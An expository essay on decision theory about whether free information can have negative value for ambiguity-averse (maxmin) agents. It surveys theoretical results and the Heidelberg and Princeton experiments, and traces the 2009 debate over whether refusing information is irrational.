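Most evidence is imperfect and leaves the probabilities uncertain. A medical trial, for example, narrows the range of likely effects of a treatment without settling how it will work in the next patient. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) considers a health service that must choose a treatment and decide whether more research is worth its cost. A single prior lets the health service rank the treatments and weight the possible results of the research, but a set of priors is not enough to do either, so the research has no definite value until we specify which decision rule the health service follows.

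Let Z be the information and let a plan be a function that assigns an option to each possible value of Z. A decision rule gives every plan a score. The value of Z under the rule is then

value of Z = (highest score of any allowed plan) − (highest score of any fixed option)

Under the maxmin rule, a plan's score is its worst case. Iskandar proves that information never has negative value if the allowed plans include the constant ones, which choose the same option whatever Z turns out to be. This is because the agent can then ignore the information by picking a constant plan, as the committed agent could with the two urns.

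This can fail when the agent has no constant plans, which choose the same option whatever the signal. In Iskandar's counterexample, the agent sees a signal that is 0 or 1, but not a second fact that is also 0 or 1. Option A pays nothing. Option B pays 1 if the signal and the hidden fact match and loses 1 if they differ. Her set of priors contains one on which they always match, one on which they never match, and all mixtures of the two. On each prior, the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without the signal, she chooses A and is sure of 0. If the rules require her to choose B for one signal value and A for the other, she plays B half the time. Her expected payoff is then −1/2 in the worst case, where the two facts never match, so the information is worth −1/2 to her.

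Iskandar presents this as a static counterpart of Bradley and Steele's result, but the two are only partly alike. An agent facing Iskandar's problem with no obligation and no commitment would choose A after either signal and lose nothing. Bradley and Steele's agent also has constant plans available, but she cannot keep to the one she likes best. Information can therefore do harm in two ways. An outside rule, such as a protocol that ties the treatment to a test result, may prevent the agent from ignoring it, or she may be free to ignore it but foresee that she won't. Iskandar's theorem rules out both, but only for someone who chooses her plan in advance and sticks to it. A health service that publishes its decision rule before a trial comes fairly close to doing this.

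The freedom to plan ahead also preserves Blackwell's ranking of experiments, in which one experiment is at least as informative as another if adding noise to its results reproduces the other's. Boğaçhan Çelen extended the ranking to maxmin agents in 2012. Under Çelen's definition, as given in Whitmeyer's *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024), an experiment is worth the best worst-case payoff that any plan based on its results can secure. An agent with the better experiment can add the noise herself and then follow whatever plan she would have used with the worse one. Her payoff is then the same under every prior, so her worst case is the same too. Whitmeyer also shows that, under one natural measure of the amount of information, its value to such an agent has diminishing returns, provided that she always gets the most useful experiment for each amount. These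 results do not carry over to the agent who cannot commit, who sometimes prefers to learn nothing even though that is at the bottom of Blackwell's ranking.

Iskandar shows that information can be worth more to a maxmin agent than it would be under any single prior in her set. Suppose that there are two states and two options. One option pays 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, and the other does the reverse. If an agent gives the first state probability x, perfect information is worth 1 − |2x − 1| to her, which is at most 1. A maxmin agent who thinks that x could be anything has a worst-case expected payoff of −1 from either option. Perfect information guarantees her 1, so it is worth 2. Her payoff without information is so low because she judges each option by the prior that is worst for it, and no single prior is worst for both. If she can toss a coin between the options, she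 can secure an expected payoff of 0 without the information, and its value drops to 1.

Iskandar also considers a less extreme, real case, the choice between standard care and a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy, using a set of priors built from rival sources of evidence. Perfect information is worth between 84 and 514 pounds per patient under the individual priors and about 189 pounds under the maxmin rule. Extreme caution can therefore make someone willing to pay more for complete information, as well as make her refuse partial information.

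### Partial information with nothing to decide

In all these cases the agent had a choice to make after the news. Jian Li removes the choice and asks how an agent who already holds a bet feels about learning part of the truth before the result. The motivating example is Bob, an economics student on the job market who goes out of his way to avoid online rumours about who has been called for interviews. He has already applied, so the rumours cannot help him, and he would rather hear everything at once.

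Li's agent works backwards. She values the bet after each possible piece of news, then applies her decision rule again to those values. Suppose she holds the bet on black-or-yellow and will hear whether the ball is yellow. If it is, her bet is worth 1, and if it isn't, the maxmin rule values it at 0, since there may be no black balls. Looking ahead, she also considers that there may be no yellow balls, in which case she is certain to hear the bad news. The prospect of this news therefore lowers the bet's value from 2/3 to 0. The two worst cases are incompatible, as they were with the two urns, because the urn must contain some black or yellow balls. An agent who multiplied out the probabilities, as Wakker's set-up requires, would still value the bet at 2/3.

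Li (2020), in *Preferences for partial information and ambiguity*, shows that this dislike of partial news is equivalent to a form of ambiguity aversion called event complementarity. Roughly, an agent with this property would rather judge a bet as a whole than piece by piece, because the pieces may be ambiguous when the whole is not. The link between ambiguity aversion and disliking partial news holds for maxmin agents, but the working version of the paper, Li (2015), finds that it does not hold in every model of ambiguity aversion. Agents with multiplier preferences, which macroeconomists use to describe people who distrust their own model, are indifferent to partial news. In a broader family that includes both maxmin and multiplier agents, some ambiguity-averse agents like it.

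The smooth model has no consistent pattern either. In Li's example, the urn again contains 20 or 40 black balls with equal weight, φ is logarithmic, and the agent will hear whether the ball is yellow. For a prize of 100 dollars, this information lowers the value of a bet on red, whose probability she already knew, from 33.3 to 32.4 dollars. It raises the value of a bet on black, whose probability she didn't know, from 31.4 to 32.4 dollars.

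When the agent also has a decision to make, Li splits the value of information into two parts. The first is the agent's gain from fitting her choice to the news, which is never negative. The second is the direct effect of expecting the news, which is never positive for a maxmin agent. The total can have either sign, but Li finds that it cannot be negative when the payoff of the agent's best uninformed option depends only on what the news reveals. A fixed payment is the simplest example. An agent who would choose it without the news can still choose it afterwards, and will give it up only for an option with a better worst case.

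A wider set of priors does not always make partial news more harmful. An agent with a single prior loses nothing by hearing whether the ball is yellow, while the maxmin agent who knows that thirty balls are red loses 2/3. If she knew nothing about the colours, her bet on black-or-yellow would already be worth 0 before the news, so the news could not lower its value.

### Clear signals and unclear ones

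An agent may be unsure about the world but know exactly how reliable her evidence is, or she may not know how far to trust the evidence. Information can be harmful even in the first case, as with the report about the yellow ball, which was perfectly reliable.

Knowing a signal's reliability helps in simple problems. Li describes an investor who can buy an asset, short-sell it, or do neither. The asset's value will be high or low, and she knows only a range for the probability that it will be high. A free signal is correct with a known probability above one half. If she would buy without the signal, her worst case is the lowest probability in the range, and it remains the worst case after either a good or a bad signal. That probability also makes good signals least likely. Because her worst case is the same throughout, the signal cannot hurt her.

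Information of unknown reliability can hurt an ambiguity-averse agent even when she knows the prior odds. Suppose she can pay 40 cents for a bet that returns 1 dollar if a fair coin has landed heads. The bet is worth 10 cents to her. Someone who saw the coin offers to tell her how it landed, but she knows only that he is right between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. Whatever he says, the chance of heads might then be as low as 30 per cent, so she no longer bets, and the tip has cost her 10 cents. If she knew he was right between 70 and 90 per cent of the time, she would bet when he said "heads" and decline when he said "tails", and the tip would be worth at least 5 cents. She is unsure of his reliability in both cases, but only in the first can she not tell whether his report makes heads more or less likely.

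People may also feel differently about not knowing how likely each signal is than about the vague beliefs a signal leaves behind, but most models give them a single attitude to both. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), in *Value of Partial Information*, use a separate function for each attitude. In their example, an agent wins a prize worth 1 if she correctly says which of two equally likely urns is in use. Urn I contains six green balls, three blue ones and one of unknown colour. Urn II contains two green, five blue and three of unknown colour. Before she answers, she may look at a ball drawn from the urn in use.

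After a green ball, the probability of urn I is at least 6/11, and after a blue one, the probability of urn II is at least 5/9. Both are above one half, so the draw is useful even if she counts only the guaranteed part. With the moderate aversion that Eichberger and Pasichnichenko assume, it is worth about 0.1. They then add ten balls whose colour and urn are both unknown to her. Her guaranteed chance is now 1/3 without a draw, but it falls to 6/21 after a green ball and 5/19 after a blue one. If she is so averse that she counts only the guaranteed part, the draw is worth about −0.06. With milder aversion, its value can still be positive.

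Eichberger and Pasichnichenko also prove a version of Blackwell's theorem for such agents. If the agent is neutral about how likely the signals are, one source is more informative than another exactly when it is worth at least as much in every decision problem, whatever her attitude to the resulting beliefs. Their definition of "more informative" requires that the beliefs after the better source average out to the beliefs after the worse one. A source that causes dilation is therefore not more informative than no information, since vague beliefs cannot average out to a precise one. Another approach, which they credit to Wang (2024), covers agents who do not know which experiment they are running. It ranks one source above another for every ambiguity attitude only if the first is better under each prior separately.

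For a maxmin agent who updates prior by prior, the cases come out as follows.

| Kind of information | Can she commit to a plan? | Sign of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Settles every fact that affects her payoff | Yes or no | Zero or positive |
| Reveals which probabilities are correct | Yes or no | Zero or positive |
| Partial, and her plan may ignore it | Yes | Zero or positive |
| Partial, and her plan has to follow the signal | Yes | Positive, zero or negative |
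| Partial, and her best uninformed option pays a fixed sum | No | Zero or positive |
| Other partial information | No | Positive, zero or negative |

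## Do people who dislike ambiguity turn down free information?

Economists have run few experiments on how people value information under ambiguity. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko name two that tested whether information can have negative value: Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023), *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, and Shishkin and Ortoleva (2023), *Ambiguous information and dilation*. The two experiments had rather different results.

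Outside the laboratory, people avoid information for many reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Someone at risk of Huntington's disease, for example, may decline a genetic test because she dreads the result. A bet on coloured balls causes little dread, so it is better for isolating the effect of ambiguity.

### Betting with and without the colour

*A Test of Information Aversion* (Kops and Pasichnichenko, 2020), an earlier version of their article, describes an experiment with 115 people in Heidelberg. The bets concern a ball drawn from an urn of 21. Five balls are green and numbered 1, and five are blue and numbered 2. Each of the other eleven is either green and numbered 3 or blue and numbered 4, in unknown proportion. One bet pays 10 euros if the ball drawn is a 1 or a 2, and the other pays 10 euros if it is a 3 or a 4. Both pay 4 euros otherwise.

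The bet on 3-or-4 wins with probability 11/21 however the eleven balls are split. Now suppose someone draws a ball and announces that it is green, so it must be a 1 or a 3. The urn holds five green 1s and anywhere from zero to eleven green 3s, so the chance of a 3 could be anything from 0 to 11/16, and the chance of a 1 anything from 5/16 to 1. If the ball is blue, the same ranges apply to a 4 and a 2 respectively. Whichever colour is announced, both bets go from a known chance of winning to an unknown one, which makes this a case of dilation.

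Participants first chose between the two bets on a ball whose colour they did not know. They then chose between the same bets on a ball from a second urn. They had the same information about this urn, but they also knew the colour of the ball drawn. Every payoff on the second urn was 50 cents higher. Finally, they chose which of their two bets to keep. Anyone who kept the bet on the first urn gave up 50 cents to bet without knowing the colour.

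An expected-utility maximiser who considers 3s and 4s equally likely puts the chance of winning on 3-or-4 at 11/21 whether or not she learns the colour, so she takes the extra 50 cents. A maxmin agent who has no idea how the eleven balls are split turns it down. Without the colour, she can expect 7.14 euros. Once she knows it, the most she can guarantee is a 5/16 chance of the prize, by betting on 1-or-2, which is worth 5.88 euros before the bonus. She would need a bonus of about 1.27 euros to accept the informed bet. Kops and Pasichnichenko calculate that 48 cents would be enough if she were sure that the urn held between four and seven 3s, so only people who allow for a fairly wide range would refuse a 50-cent bonus.

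The experimenters announced the colour before anyone made a decision, so nobody actually turned down information. Kops and Pasichnichenko chose this set-up because people cannot unlearn what they have heard, and two matching urns let the same person face the bet in both conditions. The drawback is that the last choice looks a lot like one of Ellsberg's, between a known chance and an unknown one with 50 cents added. The experiment can show that people dislike the position they are in after hearing the colour, but not whether they would foresee this and ask not to hear it.

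### How many refused, and why

Of the 115 participants, 71 (61.7 per cent) kept the uninformed bet. To test whether these were the people who dislike ambiguity, Kops and Pasichnichenko added two choices on the first urn. One was between a bet on 1, with a known chance of 5/21, and a bet on 3. The other was between a bet on 1-or-4 and a bet on 3-or-4, with a known chance of 11/21 for the latter. They classed the 39 people who took the known chance both times as ambiguity-averse, and 30 of these (77 per cent) had kept the uninformed bet. The correlation between ambiguity aversion and keeping the uninformed bet was 0.22, which is modest but statistically significant.

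Of the 76 people whom the test did not class as averse, 41 also refused and gave up the 50 cents, which an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to do. The test may have missed some aversion. It classed 68 people as neutral, and 56 of them took the ambiguous bet when the chance of winning was about a quarter and the known bet when it was about a half. Someone who expects an even split of 3s and 4s would choose this way, because the eleventh ball slightly favours those bets. So would someone who likes ambiguity when the chance of winning is low but dislikes it when the chance is about even, a combination that other experiments have often found. That person might well refuse the informed bet, because it was close to an even one.

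Refusals were correlated with ambiguity aversion, which would not have happened if people had been confused and chosen at random. Participants also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 5. The average rating fell by 1.14 points from the uninformed choice to the informed one among those who refused, and by 0.41 among the rest, as one would expect if the colour had made the choice harder for those who refused. The gap between participants' estimates of the number of green balls in each urn did not differ significantly between the two groups, so suspicion that the urns differed is unlikely to explain the refusals.

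Indifference does not explain much either, because an indifferent person would take the 50 cents. The main results held when Kops and Pasichnichenko dropped everyone who rated a preference at the lowest strength.

The check for dynamic inconsistency is harder to interpret. Forty-one participants switched bets between the uninformed and informed choices. Switching was somewhat more common among those who refused the information (39 per cent) than among the rest (30 per cent), but the difference was not significant. Kops and Pasichnichenko take this to mean that refusal is not a by-product of inconsistency. The result also fits the maxmin model rather badly. If an agent thinks there could be anywhere from three to eight 3s, then once she hears "green", she can guarantee a chance of 5/13 by betting on a 1 but only 3/8 by betting on a 3, so she should switch to the bet on 1-or-2. With a narrower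 range she would keep her original bet, but then 50 cents is usually enough to make her accept the information. Most people who refuse should therefore also switch, yet only 28 of the 71 did. Many participants seem to have disliked the unknown chance without working out a worst case.

In the published article, which adds further tests, Kops and Pasichnichenko again find that information can have negative value when it makes hedging against ambiguity impossible, and that this goes along with ambiguity aversion. They report that neither a wish to avoid complexity nor information of ambiguous reliability can reproduce the result. According to Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, most of the ambiguity-averse subjects in that study put a negative value on information.

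### Messages that may be false

*Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) describes a test of dilation using a message that could be false. A computer drew a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours and displayed a message about the ball's colour. The subject then picked a colour and won 20 dollars if it matched the ball. The message was true or reversed depending on a chip drawn from a bag with two colours of chip in unknown proportion. As with the tip of unknown reliability about a coin toss, a maxmin agent who updates prior by prior should value the bet less after any message, and should pay to avoid seeing one.

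The experimenters used lists of sure amounts to measure how much each subject valued the bet with and without a message. They also asked whether subjects would accept a smaller prize to see the message, or would want a larger one if they had to see it. The analysis covers 89 Princeton undergraduates, 35 of whom valued a bet on an ambiguous urn clearly less than a bet on an urn with known odds.

Among these 35 subjects, the median change in the value of the bet after a message was zero. The value fell for 31 per cent, rose for 11 per cent, and stayed the same for the rest. About half placed no value, positive or negative, on the message. More averse subjects did not value the message less. Their bets seemed to lose more value after a message only when the data included two people who had valued an even chance of winning 20 dollars at 18.50.

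The two experiments are easiest to compare by the share of each group that gave information a negative value.

| Attitude to ambiguity | Kops and Pasichnichenko | Shishkin and Ortoleva |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | 30 of 39 (77%) | 13 of 35 (37%) |
| Neutral | 37 of 68 (54%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Seeking | 4 of 8 (50%) | 3 of 17 (18%) |

In both experiments, many people preferred to do without free information, which is hard to reconcile with expected utility. But in Princeton, ambiguity-neutral subjects refused it slightly more often than ambiguity-averse ones, contrary to what the theory of ambiguity aversion predicts. The gap between the experiments is probably wider than the table shows, because Heidelberg subjects had to dislike the informed bet enough to give up 50 cents, while the Princeton lists could detect a dislike equivalent to about a ten-cent difference in the prize.

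The most likely reason for the difference is the kind of information. People can easily dismiss a message that might as well be a lie, but the colour of a ball is a plain fact about the bet and is hard to ignore. That would also explain why information of ambiguous reliability did not reproduce the result in the published Heidelberg study.

Shishkin and Ortoleva consider two explanations for the lack of reaction. People may update by some other rule, such as sticking to the plan that looked best before the message. Or they may first decide whether a message is worth processing, and update prior by prior only if it is. Subjects did react to some messages. Of the 17 ambiguity-seeking subjects, who should welcome a wider range of chances, 59 per cent valued the bet more after a message. When the urn itself was ambiguous, about half of the averse subjects changed their valuation, more often upwards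 than downwards. People seem to ignore messages that could only hurt them, as Bradley and Steele thought any sensible person would.

The payment method may have made the results less reliable. Both experiments paid each subject for one question picked at random. Someone who thinks of all the questions together can treat the random pick as a hedge, much as the agent with two urns could use the coin toss. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices this way, which can make an averse person look neutral. Shishkin and Ortoleva used a fresh urn and new colours for each question to make this harder. In Heidelberg, both choices in the test for ambiguity aversion concerned the same urn. Across the two questions, a participant who took the ambiguous bet both times, and so counted as ambiguity-seeking,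 had the same 8/21 overall chance of winning as one who took the known bet both times.

### What would people pay for useful evidence?

Neither experiment gave people evidence that would help them much. Bricet (2018), in *The price for instrumentally valuable information*, proposes an experiment that would, but reports no results. A subject bets on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag of 100 red and blue balls, and gets 15 euros if she is right and 5 if she is wrong. The bag's composition is ambiguous in one condition, while in another a lottery has picked it, with every composition equally likely. She can have a sample of 1, 5, 20, 50 or 200 draws with replacement. The sample's value is the sure amount she finds as good as the bet with the sample, minus the sure amount she finds as good as the bet without it.

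In Bricet's experiment, the subject must say before she sees the sample how many blue draws it would take for her to bet on blue, and the experimenter then carries out her instructions. This commits her to a plan, unlike the agent with the two urns, so the maxmin rule could not explain why Bricet's subjects would pay to avoid a sample, if they did. Kops and Pasichnichenko's participants had no such commitment, and their refusals are at least the kind of behaviour the rule predicts.

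The maxmin rule makes the odd prediction that an agent who thinks any composition possible will value the first of Bricet's draws but not the other 199. Without a sample, she can count only on the 5 euros, because the bag may hold no balls of her colour. If she sees one draw and bets on its colour, she wins with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of blue balls. This is never below one half, so her worst-case expected payoff rises to 10 euros, and the draw is worth 5 euros to her. An expected-utility maximiser who thinks all the compositions equally likely would value it at about 1.70 euros. The other 199 draws are worth nothing to the maxmin agent because the bag may be half red and half blue, in which case no amount of sampling helps. If she could toss a coin to pick her colour, she would not value even the first draw.

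Earlier experiments do not settle how much people want such evidence. In Bricet's review, Trautmann and Zeckhauser (2013) found that people bet on a known urn and passed up the chance to learn about an ambiguous one, even when they could have resolved the ambiguity completely. This looks more like overlooking the value of learning than fearing what they might learn. Ambuehl and Li (2018), however, found that people strongly preferred information that resolves ambiguity completely, though they responded too little to smaller improvements in the evidence.

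### Describing people and judging them

Models of ambiguity aversion predicted fairly well who would refuse information in the Heidelberg experiment, but were less accurate about how people bet afterwards. In the Princeton experiment they did poorly. It is also unclear how much of the refusal comes from worst-case reasoning. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian found that 55 per cent of 708 Americans preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that always gave a larger chance of winning. A maxmin agent would take the ambiguous bet, since its worst case is better. Some people apparently avoid ambiguity for its own sake, and they might refuse information that creates it even when the worst case does not get worse.

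None of this bears directly on whether refusing is rational, because most people could be making the same mistake, and refusing might be reasonable even if nobody did it. People's choices once they understand the problem better are at least more relevant. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that their subjects had only partly understood their choices. When the experimenters explained the problem further, the subjects moved towards the choices that models of ambiguity aversion predict, whether or not those choices also fitted expected utility. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as a sign that people find such behaviour appealing on reflection. One could try the same with Kops and Pasichnichenko's bets, by pointing out to people who refuse the extra 50 cents that they could take the money and bet as if they had never heard the colour.

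## Is it irrational to refuse free information?

Several economists debated this in a 2009 issue of *Economics and Philosophy*, beginning with Al-Najjar and Weinstein's *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). Many theorists regard Ellsberg's choices as a rational response to a lack of reliable information. Al-Najjar and Weinstein replied that anyone who accepts those choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, including aversion to information. They concluded that the choices are a mistake.

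Al-Najjar and Weinstein took their test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, who call a choice rational for a person if she does not regret it after someone analyses it for her without giving her new facts. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), an earlier draft of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's paper, illustrates the test with people who judge an event to be less likely than a special case of it. Most are embarrassed when someone explains the error, and they make it less often if money is at stake or they can consult each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people would be just as embarrassed by Ellsberg's choices if they saw where those choices lead when information arrives over time.

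### The charge

Their main example is the Ellsberg problem in which a maxmin agent would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow, but with red and black swapped. Thirty balls are now black, sixty are red or yellow in unknown proportion, and a winning bet pays 10. The table gives each bet's worst-case expected payoff.

| When she chooses | Red-or-yellow secures | Black-or-yellow secures |
|---|---|---|
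| Without the news | 20/3 | 10/3 |
| After hearing "not yellow" | 0 | 10/3 |

Without the news, she takes red-or-yellow, which secures 20/3, or about 6.67. If she accepts the news, she will switch to black after hearing "not yellow", which leaves her with black-or-yellow and secures only 10/3. She will therefore pay up to the difference, about 3.33, not to hear it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to a statistician who would rather ignore some of the available data. They find this especially odd in a theory of ambiguity. Theorists introduced the concept of ambiguity to describe people who lack reliable information, and one would expect such people to value information more than others do.

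She would do no better by failing to look ahead. Suppose she can take the bet on black-or-yellow for free, or pay a small fee for a bet that also wins on yellow but lets her choose between red and black if she learns the ball is not yellow. A naive agent pays the fee because she plans to bet on red, then switches to black when she learns the ball is not yellow. Whatever the ball's colour, she gets what the free bet would have paid, minus the fee. Both sides of the debate agree that this is irrational.

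Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they misapply a habit of being wary of unknown odds. The habit is sensible outside the laboratory, where the person offering a bet can often manipulate the odds. In the experiment, nobody can manipulate the urn after the subject has chosen her bet, but she is wary anyway.

### Why something has to give

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepted the calculations but denied that they were a problem. He doubted that most subjects, across many countries and age groups, were misapplying a habit. His main argument was that a theory of choice can have any two of full generality about attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency, but not all three.

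The urn shows why. The agent prefers a bet on red-or-yellow to a bet on black-or-yellow. These bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so if she is dynamically consistent, she must prefer red to black after hearing "not yellow". She also prefers a bet on black to a bet on red. Both of these bets pay nothing if the ball is yellow, so by the same reasoning she must prefer black to red after hearing "not yellow". If she is also a consequentialist, she ignores what yellow would have paid, so the two later choices are the same and she cannot prefer red in one and black in the other.

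An agent who gives up dynamic consistency may refuse information, as we have seen. Al-Najjar and Weinstein have another example for an agent who gives up consequentialism and always carries out her original plan. Suppose yellow pays 10 if she pays a price in advance, and nothing otherwise. She then hears whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black. If the price is 3, her best plan is to pay it and bet on red, which secures 3.67. If the price is 4, that plan secures only 2.67, so her best plan is not to pay and to bet on black, which secures 3.33. After "not yellow", she therefore bets on red if she has paid and on black if she hasn't, although the urn, the news and the prizes for the two colours are the same. Her choice depends on a sunk cost, which economics students are taught to ignore.

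Siniscalchi considers the price a distraction, because it only determines which plan looked best at the start. Still, he shares some of the misgivings about giving up consequentialism and would rather give up dynamic consistency.

The impossibility result does not favour either side. It shows that someone who keeps Ellsberg's choices must give up consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi takes this as a reason to accept the loss. Al-Najjar and Weinstein can take it as a reason to drop the choices, since an expected-utility maximiser keeps both properties.

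### Information and commitment

Siniscalchi also objects to the phrase "information aversion". An agent who accepts the news learns something, and she also hands the choice of bet to a later self with different preferences. Her refusal does not show which of these she minds.

He compares this with attitudes to risk. Someone who prefers an even chance of 10 or nothing to a certain 2 doesn't necessarily like risk, because the gamble also has a higher average payoff. To find out whether she likes risk, we would have to offer her a choice between the gamble and a certain 5. Similarly, to find out whether the agent dislikes information, we would have to offer her the same plan with and without it. If she could commit to betting on red, she would be indifferent between hearing whether the ball is yellow and not hearing it.

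In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, then, the information is worth nothing even to an agent who can commit, so no benefit offsets the loss of commitment. Siniscalchi changes the bets so that the information does have a benefit. The agent chooses between black-or-yellow and red alone. Without the news, she takes black-or-yellow, which secures 10/3. With the news and the ability to commit, she would plan to bet on red if the ball is not yellow and on black-or-yellow if it is. This plan wins on red or yellow and secures 20/3. Without commitment, she again switches to black after "not yellow" and secures 10/3.

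| | Original bets | Siniscalchi's bets |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the news if she can commit | 0 | 10/3 |
| Change because she cannot commit | −10/3 | −10/3 |
| Value of the news if she cannot commit | −10/3 | 0 |

With Siniscalchi's bets, the benefit and the loss cancel exactly. He also mentions a four-state example where the agent's inability to commit removes only part of the information's value. On this view, she weighs the benefit of knowing more against the benefit of controlling what she will do, and sometimes the benefit of control is larger.

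The wish to control one's later choices can also be a reason to seek information. *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment* (Kitano and Yanagita, 2026) describes a voter who worries that further news, whose content is ambiguous to her now, will sway her later self. Acquiring information that has no bearing on her objective can be the choice with the best worst case, because it can make her later self less likely to be swayed.

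### Does "commitment" answer the charge?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated this defence. They accept that a player in a game may want to commit herself to influence an opponent, and that a smoker may throw away her cigarettes because she can't reason away the craving. The agent with the urn has neither an opponent nor a craving. She adopted her way of thinking about uncertainty to help her make decisions, and she can change it if she dislikes the choices it leads to.

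Siniscalchi replies that the agent has already had the chance. If she rejects what her decision rule recommends, she should drop the rule, and theorists should study only the preferences she keeps after reflection. On this view, anyone who still complains that those preferences are inconsistent over time is expressing a personal taste. Siniscalchi also sees no useful way to distinguish a craving for cigarettes from a preference for betting on black, since both come from processes in the brain. This argument is weaker, because a preference based on bad arithmetic also comes from processes in the brain.

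Siniscalchi seems right that "averse to information" misdescribes the agent who refuses it, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein can call her irrational without using that phrase. Suppose she pays 1 to avoid the news. If she had instead heard it for free and bet on red if the ball was not yellow, she would have been better off by 1 whatever the ball's colour. Both sides call the naive agent irrational, and she too ended up worse off than she could have been in every case. Siniscalchi has to answer that the better plan was never really available to the agent who pays, because she would not have carried it out.

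The same is true of a smoker who pays someone to hide her cigarettes, since she could have kept her money and not smoked. We excuse her because she disowns the craving. The agent with the urn has no such craving to disown, which is also why the comparison with Odysseus fell short. Calling the loss "commitment" explains where it comes from, but not why the agent should want to overrule a better-informed self whose reasoning she accepts, and to that extent it restates the charge.

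The remaining disagreement is partly about how people behave, because both sides judge preferences by whether people keep them on reflection. Al-Najjar and Weinstein predict that anyone sophisticated enough to foresee the conflict will give up her ambiguity aversion, while Siniscalchi thinks that a reasonable person might not. The experiment by Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang gives Siniscalchi some support, but it concerned randomisation, not information.

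In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit Gilboa, Schmeidler and Truman Bewley, another pioneer of the field, with exposing important weaknesses in the foundations of economics. They concede that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. This leaves their own advice incomplete, because an agent who gives up ambiguity aversion needs a single probability for red, and the Bayesian method alone doesn't tell her which one to choose. The concession is consistent with their 2008 draft, where they had already called such questions important and objected only to treating the answers as matters of taste.

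*Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), also in the same issue, takes a position between the two. It agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. It proposes that a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robust choices rather than try to avoid ambiguity. What counts as robust depends on the context, so her choices may legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. If one insists on those rules, ambiguity aversion counts as "semi-rational".

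### What does the agent expect to learn?

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict with dynamic consistency rests on a mistake. A plan covers the situations the agent thinks may arise, which Hill calls the contingencies the agent envisages. Dynamic consistency should therefore apply to those situations, not to ones a theorist has chosen for her. Hill's example involves an investor in a drug company, but it has the same structure as the urn.

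Suppose the agent thinks she may hear "yellow", "not yellow" or nothing. Hill's version of dynamic consistency requires that if one bet is at least as good as another in every contingency she envisages, it is at least as good now. After "not yellow" she would prefer black-or-yellow, but if she hears nothing she would prefer red-or-yellow. Since her preference differs between contingencies, she may prefer either bet now without being inconsistent.

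In Hill's example, the agent gives a probability of 2/3 to hearing nothing and between 1/12 and 1/6 to hearing "yellow". If she combines the beliefs she expects to have in each contingency, red-or-yellow has at least a 19/36 chance of winning and black-or-yellow at least a 14/36 chance. She therefore prefers red-or-yellow, as in Ellsberg's problem, and is both consequentialist and dynamically consistent in Hill's sense. Awkwardly, her probability for black now ranges from 10/36 to 17/36, although she has been told that exactly a third of the balls are black.

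If she is certain that she will hear either "yellow" or "not yellow", there are only two contingencies. Hill proves that a dynamically consistent agent's set of priors must then be rectangular. This means that the set contains every combination of a probability for yellow that she considers possible and a distribution over black and red that she considers possible given "not yellow". No rectangular set produces Ellsberg's choices. According to Hill, an agent who makes those choices is therefore either dynamically inconsistent or not expecting exactly this news.

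An offer of information changes what she expects to hear, so Hill thinks it can also change what she believes before any news arrives. She should judge each option by the beliefs she would have just after choosing it. Hill compares this with buying property insurance, where the buyer should consider how likely damage is if she is insured. The usual argument for information aversion applies the same Ellsberg beliefs to both accepting and refusing, which Hill regards as an error. If she is dynamically consistent in Hill's sense, the information is guaranteed to have non-negative value whatever bets she faces if and only if her set of priors after accepting lies inside her set after refusing.

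For example, suppose she already expects to hear whether the ball is black, and someone offers to tell her whether it is yellow. Hearing both would tell her the exact colour. In Hill's example, her probability for black then stays at 1/3 and her range for yellow narrows, so she has no reason to refuse. But she might think that the new information would replace the old. In that version, she gives yellow a probability between 1/5 and 3/5, and her probability for black widens from exactly 1/3 to between 2/15 and 4/5. If she must choose between a bet on black and a bet on red, each with a prize of 10, she can secure 3.33 by refusing the information but only 1.33 by accepting it.

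Hill concludes that an ambiguity-averse agent turns down information only if taking it means losing other information she expected to get. This seems a good reason, and an expected-utility maximiser might also refuse one test to keep another. But the other information plays a slightly strange role in Hill's calculation. An agent who refuses the offered information bets before the other information arrives, so it can't help her choose a bet. It matters only because when she expects it, she has a precise probability for black.

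### When there is nothing to displace

In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example, an agent who refuses the news hears nothing, so accepting it cannot make her miss any other news. After refusing, she thinks the chance of black is exactly 1/3 and the chance of yellow could be anything from 0 to 2/3. After accepting, she is certain to hear "yellow" or "not yellow", so by Hill's result her set must be rectangular. This rectangular set must also lie inside the original one to guarantee that the information cannot hurt her.

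Only a single prior can meet both conditions. If the chance of yellow is 0, black must have a chance of 1/3 given "not yellow" to keep its overall chance at 1/3. If the chance of yellow is 1/3, black must have a chance of 1/2 given "not yellow". The second number depends on the first, but in a rectangular set the two must vary independently, so neither can vary at all. Hill points out that a single prior from the original set always satisfies the condition, and uses this to show that ambiguity-averse agents need not refuse information. Here, a single prior is the only way to satisfy it. The agent would have to settle on an exact number of yellow balls when she agreed to hear about one draw, before learning anything about the urn.

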